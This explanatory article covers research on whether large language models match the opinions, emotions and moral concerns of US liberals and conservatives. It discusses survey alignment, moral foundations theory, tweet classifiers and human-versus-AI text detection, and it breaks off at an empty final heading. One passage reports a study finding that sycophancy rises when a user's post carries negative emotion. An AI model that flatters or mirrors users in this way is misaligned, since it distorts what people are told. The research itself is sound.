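# Whose emotions and moral views large language models reflect

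## How a model can share a group's opinions but not its emotions or morals

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from huge amounts of human writing, and most publicly used models have also learned from people who rated or corrected their answers. The people who supplied this writing and feedback were not a random sample of humanity, so researchers have asked whose opinions, feelings and moral convictions a model's output resembles. Most have studied political opinions. A smaller body of work examines the emotions that a model expresses in its text or attributes to people, and the moral concerns its output reflects.

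A claim that a model reflects a group is a claim about the model's output. Researchers give the model a question or topic, collect what members of the group said about it, and measure how similar the two sets of responses are. This comparison doesn't require the model to hold a view or feel anything. In *Large language model psychometrics*, a review of attempts to give models psychological tests, Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025) treat a model's "values" as a regular pattern in its responses and make no claim about an inner state behind it.

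Developers usually train a model in two phases, and the difference matters for nearly every result on this subject. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from books, articles and websites. This produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. The developer then trains it further, on a smaller set of human-written examples or on human feedback, so that it follows instructions. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. To get a tweet about abortion from a base model, researchers write the opening words of a sentence that introduces such a tweet and let the model finish it. They can simply ask an instruction-tuned model for one. Prompting a model without naming a group for it to speak for is called default prompting.

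### The opinion studies

Pollsters had already collected the human half of the data on opinions, so the comparison started there. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question they read off the probability that the model gave to each answer option. They then compared that distribution with the answers of the US public and of 60 demographic groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. Their measure of similarity, averaged over a set of questions $Q$, is

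$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\left(1-\frac{W(D_1(q),D_2(q))}{N-1}\right)$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the two answer distributions, $N$ is the number of options and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least work it takes to turn one distribution into the other by moving probability along the answer scale. Suppose that everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that puts all its probability on the neighboring option, "A fair amount", scores 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. A model that puts everything on "Not at all" scores 0.

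Each of the 60 groups was closer in opinion to the overall US public than any of the nine models was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. Base models came closest to people with lower incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models came closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes. No model represented people over 65, widowed people or Mormons well.

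OpenAI's instruction-tuned model text-davinci-003 leaned liberal, but it resembled liberals less than the earlier base model davinci did. Davinci's similarity scores were nearly equal, at 0.774 with liberals and 0.772 with very conservative people, while text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.661. Part of the reason seems to be that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, while actual liberals disagree with one another. On religion, its answers were closer to those of conservatives.

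Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, extended the comparison across countries. They put 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey to one instruction-tuned model from Anthropic. They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions of answers, which ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, but they could still differ widely from Americans' answers on a single question. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%. In the surveys, the economy was the choice of 41.2% of people in the United States, 48.67% in Turkey and 83.08%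 in Russia.

Durmus and colleagues also asked the model how someone from a particular country would answer. On average this moved its responses closer to those of people in that country, but in at least one case it exaggerated their views. About 31% of Russians, and about as many Americans, call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model gave that answer a probability of 0.8% by default and 73.9% when asked to answer as a Russian would, so the prompt increased its error from about 30 to about 43 percentage points. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country did not bring the answers closer to those of people who speak the language.

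These models are several generations old, and their scores are mostly of historical interest. The design is still used, and it still has a limitation that Santurkar and colleagues pointed out. People rarely use a chatbot to fill in a survey, and it was an open question whether a lean in multiple-choice answers carried over to free text. Free text also has a tone, which multiple-choice answers lack.

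### One stance, two emotions

*Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two statements about face masks during the COVID-19 pandemic. One begins "Every mask we wear is a badge of honor" and speaks of love and respect for the community. The other begins "It's heartbreaking to see the impact of not wearing masks" and speaks of lives lost. Both writers favor masks and would give the same answer to a survey question about mask mandates. On that question, a model that wrote only proud, affectionate tweets would seem to match perfectly a group that mostly wrote grieving ones.

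Zihao He and colleagues therefore separate positional alignment, which is how closely a model's stated opinions match a group's, from affective alignment, which is how closely the emotional and moral tone of its text matches that of the group's text on the same subject. They score affective alignment as the similarity between two distributions, much as the opinion studies did. In USC Viterbi's *Not Feeling It* (2024), an article from the researchers' own university, He argues that people trust a model's writing more when its tone matches their expectations. This is plausible, but the experiment only compared texts and did not test the claim on readers.

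"A model's emotions" can refer to three separate abilities. A model expresses an emotion when it writes text that carries one, such as an angry tweet about a mandate. It attributes an emotion when it states what someone feels or would feel, for instance that a conservative mother would be afraid. It recognizes an emotion when it labels someone else's tweet as sad. A good result on one ability is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model could label the anger in conservatives' tweets accurately, attribute far too much anger to conservatives when asked to imagine them, and still write cheerful tweets.

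All three need a vocabulary of emotions, and researchers generally use a fixed list. He and colleagues use anticipation, joy, love, trust, optimism, anger, disgust, fear, sadness, pessimism and surprise. A plain list treats every mismatch as equally bad, although a model that writes with love where people write with joy is closer than one that writes with anger. The psychologist Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions gives a way to measure how far apart emotions are. It arranges eight basic emotions in a circle, with related ones side by side and opposites facing each other. The agreement between two emotions falls in proportion to the angle between them, from 1 when they share a direction to 0 when they are opposite. Joy and trust, which are 45 degrees apart, get 0.75, and joy and sadness get 0. He and colleagues use these values to give partial credit for near misses. They could do nothing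 similar for moral concerns, because nobody had worked out a comparable map of those.

### Moral foundations theory

For the moral half of affect, most of this research draws on moral foundations theory. Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed it in 2004 to explain why moral judgments vary so much between cultures yet share recurring themes. They argued that people everywhere start with a small set of intuitive concerns, which each culture develops in its own way. The usual version of the theory has five of these concerns. The examples below paraphrase short scenarios that Kirgis (2025) gave to language models in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*.

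| Foundation | Concern | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Dislike of others' suffering | A teenager laughs at an amputee on the subway |
| Fairness | Dislike of cheating | A student copies a classmate's answers in a final exam |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | An employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year |
| Authority | Respect for authority and tradition | A girl takes the car after curfew, against her father's orders |
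| Purity (or sanctity) | Aversion to contamination and degradation | A man has sex with a frozen chicken and then cooks it for dinner |

Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are the binding foundations, which hold groups and institutions together. Some versions of the theory add a sixth foundation, liberty, which a person violates by coercing someone, such as when a man tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party.

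The theory is known largely for a finding about American politics. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations*, Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009) ran four studies. They asked people how relevant various concerns were to right and wrong, had them judge moral statements and scenarios, tested their reactions to taboo trade-offs, and counted foundation-related words in religious sermons. Liberals consistently relied more on care and fairness than on the other three, the binding foundations, while conservatives drew on all five more equally. The two groups differ mostly on the binding foundations. Liberals score only slightly higher on care and fairness, so the result does not mean that conservatives care little about suffering. The sermon study most resembles the later work on language models, because it looked for moral concerns in text that people had written for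 other purposes.

### The questionnaire and the vignettes

The Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which recurs in studies of models, has 30 items in two parts. In one part, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is wrong. One such consideration is whether some people "were treated differently from others". In the other part, they say whether they agree or disagree with moral statements.

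Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, revised the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as the MFQ-2, partly in answer to critics. ("WEIRD" stands for the Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies that supply most psychological data.) Items meant to measure the same foundation had often correlated poorly with one another, especially outside such societies. Critics had also objected that "fairness" combined two ideas. The MFQ-2 separates them into equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit), and a person can value both. According to *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*, progressives give priority to care and especially equality, conservatives rate all six foundations as important, and proportionality appeals to both sides. The MFQ-2 has 36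 items, and PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* (2024) reports reliability between .73 and .95 across 19 nations.

Both questionnaires ask about people's principles, which can differ from how they judge an act when they see it. Clifford and colleagues devised the Moral Foundations Vignettes in 2015 to measure these judgments. Each vignette is a single sentence, beginning "You see", about an act that violates one moral foundation and, as far as possible, no other. Respondents rate the act from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Kirgis gave models the same scale.

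The fairness vignettes involve cheating and free riding and deliberately leave out inequality, so they are closer to proportionality than to equality. Among the original human respondents, fairness ratings on the vignettes had no clear relation to political ideology, while fairness scores on the MFQ did. A model can therefore look liberal on fairness when tested with the MFQ and neutral when tested with the vignettes. Kirgis goes too far in calling the original respondents nationally representative. They were members of a US online panel, aged 18 to 40, whom the researchers had balanced between liberals, moderates and conservatives.

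### Doubts about the foundations

The main rival theory holds that all moral judgment stems from perceiving harm. In *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, Schein and Gray (2017) define harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim, as people intuitively perceive it, whether or not an outside observer would agree. On this account, conservatives condemn disloyalty or unchastity because they see victims where liberals do not. Foundations are then labels for kinds of values, like genres of music, rather than separate mental mechanisms. Schein and Gray are especially skeptical of purity because its supposedly harmless wrongs tend to be bizarre, as in the frozen chicken example, and participants say they see harm in them when asked.

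In their reply for SPSP, the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Haidt, Graham and Ditto concede that harm is the most common moral concern, at least in Western cultures, but deny that it is the only one. They object that the rival camp's tests show at most that harm is central, a much weaker claim than that all moral concerns reduce to it. One set of experiments used samples of 79 to 111 people and counted moderates as conservatives, which would blur any difference between liberals and conservatives. They also suggest that the harm theory may only shift the question to why the two groups see harm in different things.

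In twelve studies, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, 2026) found that people's assumptions about who is especially vulnerable (the environment, marginalized groups, the powerful or the divine) explained the link between ideology and moral judgment, usually better than moral foundations did. Changing those assumptions experimentally also changed people's moral evaluations. This is the strongest evidence so far for the harm view, although the foundations may still explain part of the link.

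Even Schein and Gray keep the foundations as categories of values, so whichever side of the dispute is right, it makes sense to report that a model's tweets use more language of care than conservatives' tweets do. But the dispute leaves the explanation for that difference in doubt. If the harm theorists are right, a model could match a group's mix of foundations exactly and still identify different victims than the group does, and a foundation score would not show this.

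Scores from two countries are comparable only if the questionnaire works the same way in both, which psychologists call measurement invariance. Atari and colleagues describe a test of a 20-item MFQ in 27 countries that found it lacked this invariance. Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable*, found support for five foundations across 30 societies, but the individual items related to the foundations differently in WEIRD and other cultures. So even if the five concerns turn up widely, there is reason to distrust a claim that a model's purity score is closer to Iran's than to America's. Comparisons of liberals with conservatives inside the United States are more reliable. It is also unclear whether "purity" means the same thing for a model as for a person, a question Ye and colleagues regard as fundamental to this kind of testing.

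### Tasks without a single right answer

Whose emotions and moral views a model reflects matters most in practice when people use the model to judge what others write. Hate-speech detection and content moderation are subjective tasks. Careful people disagree about the right label because their values or experiences differ, and this doesn't mean that one of them is mistaken. The annotators who label texts for such systems may split over whether a post is offensive, so a model that gives one label in effect sides with some of them.

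He and colleagues imagine a model that moderates an online discussion and encounters a comment saying that wearing a mask "is a personal choice, not a public responsibility". They suggest that a model aligned with conservatives would let the comment stand because such a model puts liberty and authority first, while a model aligned with liberals might flag it as an offense against care and fairness. This moral analysis is debatable. Liberty is not among the five foundations they go on to measure, and respect for authority could just as well count against the comment, since mask mandates came from public authorities. Even so, the two models could recognize the same stance in the comment but disagree about whether to remove it.

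## Measuring how closely a model's tone matches a group's

To measure affective alignment, He and colleagues collected tweets by liberals and conservatives, had language models write tweets on the same topics, and used the same software to detect emotions and moral concerns in both. They then scored each model's alignment with each group between 0 and 1. The meaning of a score depends on choices the researchers made at every step.

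### Collecting the tweets

The human tweets come from two existing collections. One has 270 million tweets about COVID-19 from 2.1 million users, posted in 2020 and 2021. The other has about 12 million tweets about abortion from about a million users, posted between January 2022 and January 2023. In the middle of that period, the US Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, the ruling that had protected abortion rights nationwide.

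He and colleagues kept users whom a program could place in a US state, and estimated each user's politics from the news sites they linked to. The sites' political leanings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. A user who mostly shared left-leaning outlets counted as a liberal.

The researchers sorted the tweets by subject using a keyword method from *Pandemic Culture Wars* (Rao, Guo and colleagues, 2023). The method picks out tweets on broad issues such as masking or vaccines. GPT-4 then grouped the keywords into narrower topics, such as "mask mandates and policies", and the researchers checked the groups by hand. This gave 26 topics for COVID-19 and 24 for abortion. They dropped topics with fewer than 1,000 tweets from either side, which by their own counts leaves 24 and 22. Two of the remaining abortion topics, both about alternatives such as adoption, each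 have exactly 183,936 liberal tweets and 51,125 conservative tweets. These are probably the same tweets, in which case that subject counts twice in the average.

The researchers tested 36 models, classing 24 as base models and 12 as instruction-tuned. Each model wrote 2,000 tweets on each topic. Small changes in wording can alter what a model writes, so the researchers drew each prompt at random from a set of ten. Typical prompts were "In a tweet about [topic], it's said that:" for base models and "Share your thoughts on [topic] in a tweet." for instruction-tuned ones. They used another set of prompts to ask for a liberal or conservative viewpoint.

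They set the temperature, which controls how varied a model's output is, to 0.9. This choice may not matter much. In *Expressing Social Emotions* (2026), which had models rate emotions on a scale, raising the temperature did not bring any model consistently closer to human answers.

### From tweets to a score

A classifier called SpanEmo gives every tweet a confidence score for each of the eleven emotions. A second classifier, DAMF, does the same for the positive and negative sides of each moral foundation, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. Averaging these scores over all of a group's or model's tweets on a topic gives its emotional and moral profiles for that topic.

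He and colleagues describe this step ambiguously. They write that they average "over all tweets with that emotion". Read literally, this would measure how confident the classifier is about angry tweets, for example, rather than how common angry tweets are. They presumably meant the latter, because they interpret the results as the amount of each emotion in a set of tweets.

A tweet can carry several emotions, so the averages may not add up to 1. They must be rescaled to form a distribution, which removes information about strength. If conservatives' tweets had the same mix of emotions as liberals' but twice as much of each, the two groups would match perfectly.

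The score of a model $f$ against a group $g$ over a set $T$ of $n$ topics is

$$S^{T}(f,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\mathrm{JSD}\big(\hat{D}(t_i),D(t_i)\big)\Big)$$

where $\hat{D}(t_i)$ is the distribution in the model's tweets on topic $t_i$ and $D(t_i)$ is the distribution in the group's tweets. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which Durmus and colleagues had used for survey answers. To find it for two distributions $P$ and $Q$, first take their midpoint, $M=(P+Q)/2$, and then compute

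$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k P_k\log_2\frac{P_k}{M_k}+\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k Q_k\log_2\frac{Q_k}{M_k}}$$

With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The score reverses this scale, so 1 means a perfect match.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are only three emotions and one topic, and the tweets have these profiles:

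| | Anger | Fear | Optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Group B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Model | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The midpoint between the model and group A is (0.3, 0.15, 0.55). The two sums in the formula are 0.215 for the model and 0.189 for the group. Their average is 0.202, and its square root is 0.45, so the score is about 0.55. The same calculation gives 0.56 for the model and group B, and 0.89 for groups A and B.

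The model's similarity scores, 0.55 with group A and 0.56 with group B, are well below the 0.89 between the two groups, which serves as the partisan baseline. The model is therefore much farther from both groups than they are from each other. Comparing 0.55 with 0.56 shows that it is only slightly nearer to B. Reporting only that the model "leans toward B" would be accurate but would omit the more important fact that it writes cheerful tweets where both groups write angry or fearful ones.

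Conversely, a model can lean much more strongly toward one group yet resemble each group more than the groups resemble each other. An invented model with the profile (0.42, 0.28, 0.30), for example, would score 0.98 with B and 0.91 with A. He and colleagues report both comparisons. Nearly all their models fell below the partisan baseline, and on COVID-19 all of them were nearer to liberals.

### What the closeness weighting does

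The example so far treats the three emotions as unrelated. He and colleagues adjust the emotional profiles first, using the closeness values from Plutchik's wheel. Each emotion keeps its own share and gains a portion of every other emotion's share, in proportion to how close the two are. Anger and fear have a closeness of 0, and optimism has a closeness of 0.625 to anger and 0.375 to fear.

Group A's anger therefore becomes 0.5 + (0.625 × 0.3), or about 0.69. Adjusting the other emotions the same way and rescaling gives A a profile of (0.41, 0.19, 0.41) and the model a profile of (0.32, 0.21, 0.47), which are far more alike than before. The model now scores about 0.92 with A and 0.94 with B, and the two groups score 0.93 with each other.

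The weighting raised every score, as it usually will, because nearly all pairs of emotions count as at least slightly close. It also changed the conclusion by putting the model closer to B than A is. The groups differ in how much anger and fear they express, and those two emotions are as far apart as possible on the wheel. The model differs from the groups mainly by writing optimistically where they write angrily, and optimism is closer to anger on the wheel than fear is. But most readers would probably say that an angry tweet about masks has more in common with a fearful one than with an optimistic one.

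This doesn't overturn the finding that models fall below the baseline, since He and colleagues obtained it with the weighting in place. With other profiles, the weighting could favor the groups instead of the model, and publishing unweighted scores as well would show how much the results depend on it. Because of the weighting, an emotion score of 0.9 is hard to interpret without the baseline for the same topics. Emotion scores also can't be compared with moral scores, because the moral profiles aren't weighted. In the researchers' graphs of models' default scores, the scale goes down to 0.6 for emotions and 0.3 for moral foundations. The weighting may explain much of this difference.

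### When one classifier scores both sides

SpanEmo and DAMF make many mistakes. Researchers usually summarize a classifier's performance with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (for anger, the share of tweets flagged as angry that are angry) and recall (the share of angry tweets that are flagged). A perfect score is 1. SpanEmo has an F1 of 0.713 on a standard set of tweets, pooled over all emotions, and DAMF has 0.71 on a sample of the COVID-19 tweets. He and colleagues also cite an average accuracy above 0.9 for SpanEmo on some of the abortion tweets, but accuracy can be high even when a classifier misses a rare emotion entirely. If only one tweet in twenty expressed surprise, a classifier that never reported surprise would be 95% accurate on it.

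They reply that the errors matter little because the same classifier scores both the human and the model tweets, and they are interested only in the difference. This works for large differences if the classifier errs in the same way on both, but even a shared error can reverse a small lean toward one group. Suppose that in the worked example, without weighting, the classifier mistakes half of all anger for optimism in both human and model tweets. The model's scores rise to 0.70 with A and 0.68 with B, and the groups' score with each other barely moves, from 0.89 to 0.90. The model is still far from both groups, but it is now nearer to A, when before it was nearer to B.

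A classifier error distorts the score more when it affects only the model's tweets or only the human ones. Suppose a model writes with exactly group A's mix of emotions, but the classifier labels half the anger in the model's tweets as optimism and labels the human tweets correctly. The model should score 1 with A but instead scores 0.76, well below the baseline of 0.89. The classifier's error alone would make the model appear farther from people than two rival groups are from each other.

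Statisticians call this differential error. The literature review in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) found that social scientists who use text classifiers almost never discuss or correct for the classifiers' errors. Although He and colleagues do discuss these errors, they report accuracy only for tweets written by people.

Some evidence suggests that emotion classifiers perform differently on model text than on human text. Alsadhan (2026), in *Is AI Catching Up to Human Expression?*, had six models write 1,000 tweets each for ten emotions, and found that classifiers trained on human text did poorly on the models' tweets and vice versa. A separate classifier distinguished human from model text with an F1 above 0.95. The task was harder than He and colleagues' in one respect, because Alsadhan forbade the models to name the emotion they were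 conveying. Some of the classifiers' errors may also have occurred because the models failed to convey the emotion.

Classifier errors can also differ between groups of people. In *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men*, Smirnov, Aroyehun and colleagues (2026) used 1.7 million posts whose writers had tagged their own mood. All types of classifier they tried, including large language models, made more errors on men's posts. In 48% of the combinations of classifier and mood, this difference alone could make an emotion look over 10% more common in a group of women than in an equally emotional group of men. If the conservatives in a Twitter sample include more men than the liberals do, some of the measured difference between them will come from the classifier, making the partisan baseline inaccurate.

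The direct remedy would be for people to label a sample of the model-written tweets, and to compare the classifiers' errors on those with their errors on human tweets. Zihao He and colleagues instead suggest that future work could use the large models themselves to judge affect, since SpanEmo and DAMF are built on BERT, a much smaller and older language model.

### How well classifiers detect moral foundations

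Guo, Mokhberian and Lerman (2023) introduced DAMF in *A Data Fusion Framework for Multi-Domain Morality Learning*. They wanted a classifier that would work on unfamiliar kinds of text, so they trained it on several datasets at once. One part of the system predicts which dataset a text came from, and the rest is trained to make that prediction impossible, so that it learns features that all the datasets share.

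This helped, but not enough to make DAMF reliable on datasets whose labels it had not seen in training. When Guo and colleagues tested it on such datasets, its best F1 scores were 0.61 on COVID-19 tweets, 0.43 on a large general collection of tweets, 0.40 on tweets by members of Congress and 0.21 on news articles. The 0.71 that He and colleagues report comes from a version trained partly on tweets of the same kind, but that version had no labels for model-written tweets.

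Some moral sentiment classifiers perform much worse on a platform they weren't trained on. In *Fairness Metric Design Exploration in Multi-Domain Moral Sentiment Classification using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), models trained on Twitter found only about 4% of the Reddit comments that expressed care and 1% to 2% of those that expressed authority. Performance on care dropped much less when models trained on Reddit were tested on Twitter.

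Skórski and Landowska (2025), in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, asked whether researchers could skip this training and simply prompt a large model to find the foundations. They compared several models from Anthropic and OpenAI with DeBERTa, a successor of BERT that they fine-tuned, meaning that they trained it further on labeled examples. These are their results on Twitter for DeBERTa and for Claude Sonnet 4, with a simple prompt:

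| Foundation | F1, DeBERTa trained on Twitter | F1, DeBERTa trained on Reddit | F1, Claude Sonnet 4 | Cases that Sonnet 4 missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 25% |
| Fairness | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 32% |
| Loyalty | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 68% |
| Authority | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 58% |
| Purity | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 65% |

The prompted model did worst on the binding foundations, where liberals and conservatives differ most. With more elaborate prompts, it found more of the cases it had missed but also produced more false positives.

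A month later, the same two researchers published nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025). They tested Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick on more than 100,000 texts and found that the models typically ranked in the top quarter of human annotators. On average, the models missed 19.4% of moral content, compared with 52.7% for the humans, but they raised false alarms in 16.1% of cases, compared with 10.1% for the humans. On the Twitter collection, Sonnet 4 missed 20% of loyalty content and 8% of purity content, compared with 68% and 65% in the earlier paper.

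The main change was in how the correct labels were decided. In the earlier study, a tweet counted as being about loyalty if any annotator had said so, so a model could be marked wrong for disagreeing with a single over-eager annotator. The later study used a statistical model to estimate how reliable each annotator was and infer the most probable label. This is a better way to treat disagreement, but the language model being tested was included as an annotator, so it helped determine the labels it was graded against. Its own label carried a lot of weight for the news texts, which had only about 1.3 human labels each. Still, an independent expert agreed with the models in most of a selected set of cases where they had found more moral content than people had, so the high human miss rate is probably real to some extent.

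More recent work supports neither study entirely. In *Less Is Moral*, Fu and Rizoiu (2026) compared their own fine-tuned classifier, CHARM, with other fine-tuned classifiers and with prompted models on nine datasets. CHARM beat the prompted models on Twitter and Reddit, where it had training data, scoring 0.72. On the five datasets it had not trained on, its F1 ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, and a prompted model with 32 billion parameters beat it on one of them, the Moral Foundations Vignettes, 0.79 to 0.67. Fine-tuning still seems the better choice for text like the training data, but its advantage shrinks or disappears on other text. None of these studies tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well do better, or tweets written by a model.

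### Twitter users as stand-ins for a group

Even with a perfect classifier, the method would compare the models only with liberals and conservatives who use Twitter. It can identify users as liberal or conservative only if they link to news sites, and such users are likely to follow politics more closely than most. It also averages over tweets rather than people, so someone who posts fifty times about vaccines counts fifty times as much as someone who posts once.

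The people who post most are not typical of their political side. Rao and colleagues found that political elites used more moral language than ordinary users on most COVID-19 issues, and that conservatives used more negative moral language than liberals. A group's profile therefore depends partly on how many politicians and commentators are in the sample.

The samples are also uneven. There are about four liberal tweets for every conservative one on mask mandates, and about 24 for every one on women's reproductive rights. Conservatives wrote more on the fetal rights debate. Since each group has its own profile, the imbalance doesn't bias the scores directly. But it suggests that people post about the parts of a dispute that move them. A person with mild views on mask mandates usually posts nothing, while a model given that topic has to produce 2,000 tweets even with no instructions about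 tone. Some of the gap between people and models may therefore arise because the human tweets come mostly from people who felt strongly enough to write.

Liberals and conservatives on Twitter share a platform, its slang and the news of the day, which probably makes their tweets more alike in tone than their politics would suggest and so raises the partisan baseline. Letters to a newspaper about masks might also fall below that baseline, even though people wrote them. Testing whether the models' tone differs from that of people in general, or only from that of Twitter users, would require a second human sample from outside Twitter.

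### Free text or questionnaires

The alternative is to give models a questionnaire or a set of moral scenarios, as Kirgis did with the vignettes. The answers are numbers, so researchers don't need a classifier to measure tone, and they can put the same questions to a representative sample of people. Zihao He and colleagues object that people's open-ended writing probably differs from their answers to fixed questions, and that a questionnaire can't fully capture how they express feelings and morals on a particular topic. Free text can also reveal a tone that researchers didn't think to ask about.

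Questionnaires also involve arbitrary choices, such as the language of the prompts. In *Expressing Social Emotions*, models' ratings of emotions matched those of Mexicans and Chileans better overall when the prompts were in English rather than Spanish.

Writing a tweet on demand is also an unusual task for a chatbot, which mostly replies to people. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used a measure closely related to He and colleagues' to compare the emotions in a user's post with those in the model's reply. The two differed more when the context included an emotional state, and most when that state was negative. A low score isn't necessarily a fault in a conversation, though, because a calm reply to a furious post would score low and many users would want a calm reply.

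## The emotional tone of model-written text compared with people's

Under default prompting, nearly all of the 36 models that He and colleagues tested matched the tone of both parties less well than the parties matched each other. The pattern was similar for emotions and moral foundations. GPT-3.5, one of the most capable models in the test, matched people less well than base models did. These results are dated, since the models came out in 2022 and 2023.

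In tweets about mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2, Meta's open model, expressed much less anger and disgust than people of either party, and much more optimism. Their moral language was more about care and loyalty and less about harm and subversion, so they tended to praise good conduct where people denounced bad conduct. Their tweets also clustered on fewer emotions than people's did. He and colleagues suspect that developers who were worried about risks trained the models to sound optimistic.

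The models' partisan lean depended on the subject. On COVID-19, all 36 were closer to liberals, and the difference was statistically significant. On abortion, some leaned slightly liberal and others slightly conservative, with no significant difference. He and colleagues suggest that the models learned about COVID-19 largely from social media, where liberals dominate. They suggest that both sides of the abortion debate had more equal space in the training data because Americans had argued about it for decades in many other places. They didn't test this explanation, which would require examining the training data.

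Another possible explanation is the models' cheerful tone. Rao and colleagues found that conservatives used more negative moral language about COVID-19 than liberals did, so any cheerful writer would probably sound more like liberals on that subject. After the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade, liberals had reason to be angry too, and a cheerful writer would have sounded unlike either side. This explanation is also untested, and it fits instruction-tuned models better than base models, which leaned liberal on COVID-19 without being trained to be pleasant.

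Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. Newer studies compare the tone of models with that of people, but most don't divide the people by party, so they can't show which party the models sound more like.

### How easily a classifier can tell the difference

Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, had nine open models imitate particular social media users. They took 20 real replies from each of 250 users of X, 492 users of Reddit's r/politics forum and 59 clusters of similar Bluesky accounts. Each model received the message the person had answered and a description of the person, then wrote a one-sentence reply in that person's style. The researchers trained a classifier on equal numbers of human and model replies, so random guessing would be right half the time.

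The classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. Pagan and colleagues then tried to make the replies harder to detect. Adding ten of the person's earlier replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and adding relevant earlier posts lowered it by another 2 to 10. Fine-tuning the model on human replies helped in some cases but made the replies easier to detect in others. Finally, they had each model write 20 candidate replies and used a second classifier to pick the most human-looking one, which typically lowered accuracy by another 5 to 10 points. After these changes, they put detection accuracy at 70% to 80%.

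Base models were generally harder to detect than instruction-tuned ones, and a model with 70 billion parameters was no harder to detect than models with about 8 billion. All the models were fairly weak even when the study appeared, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

Pagan and colleagues trained another classifier on features that people can interpret, such as word count, emoji and a toxicity score, to find out which ones distinguished the models' text from people's. Toxicity was among the most useful features for nearly every model on all three platforms. The ranking doesn't show whether the models or the people were more toxic, but *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), which shares an author with their study, summarizes their result as models using considerably less toxic language than people.

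Pagan and colleagues counted words in 194 categories and found that human and model-written replies also differed in their use of words for positive emotion, affection and optimism on more than one platform, and for aggression on Reddit. The most categories differed on Reddit and the fewest on Bluesky. The sample sizes follow the same order (9,840 human replies from Reddit, 5,000 from X and 1,180 from Bluesky), and small differences are easier to detect in a large sample, so the ranking may reflect sample size rather than how hard each platform is to imitate.

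Pagan and colleagues conclude that emotional language is still the clearest sign of artificial text, but their own results make this less clear. After the improvements, average word length became the most useful feature on all three platforms, and many of the differences in emotion words disappeared. On X, the number of word categories that often differed fell from between 15 and 20 to seven, and only three of the nine models still showed any of them. The remaining differences were mainly in positive emotion on X and Bluesky, negative emotion on Reddit, and toxicity. Toxicity became relatively more important on X and Reddit, but a feature can move up a ranking because the others have become less useful.

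They also report a trade-off between sounding human and matching what the person had said. They measured closeness in meaning as the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the model's reply and the real one, where a score near 0 means the two have little in common and 1 is a perfect match. On Reddit, the prompts and fine-tuning that made replies hardest to detect lowered the median similarity from 0.25 to 0.20. Picking the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply raised it to 0.36, while picking the most human-looking candidate gave 0.19.

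"Trade-off" seems too strong a word for this. The two ways of picking chose the same reply 5% to 10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%. If the two goals conflicted, the choices should match less often than chance. Picking the most human-looking candidate also lost almost nothing in meaning, because the median was already down to 0.20. It is safer to conclude that meeting one goal doesn't ensure meeting the other. A model can pick up a person's tone and still say something quite different from what that person said, which is the reverse of sharing a group's opinions in the wrong tone.

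### Models in conversation with each other

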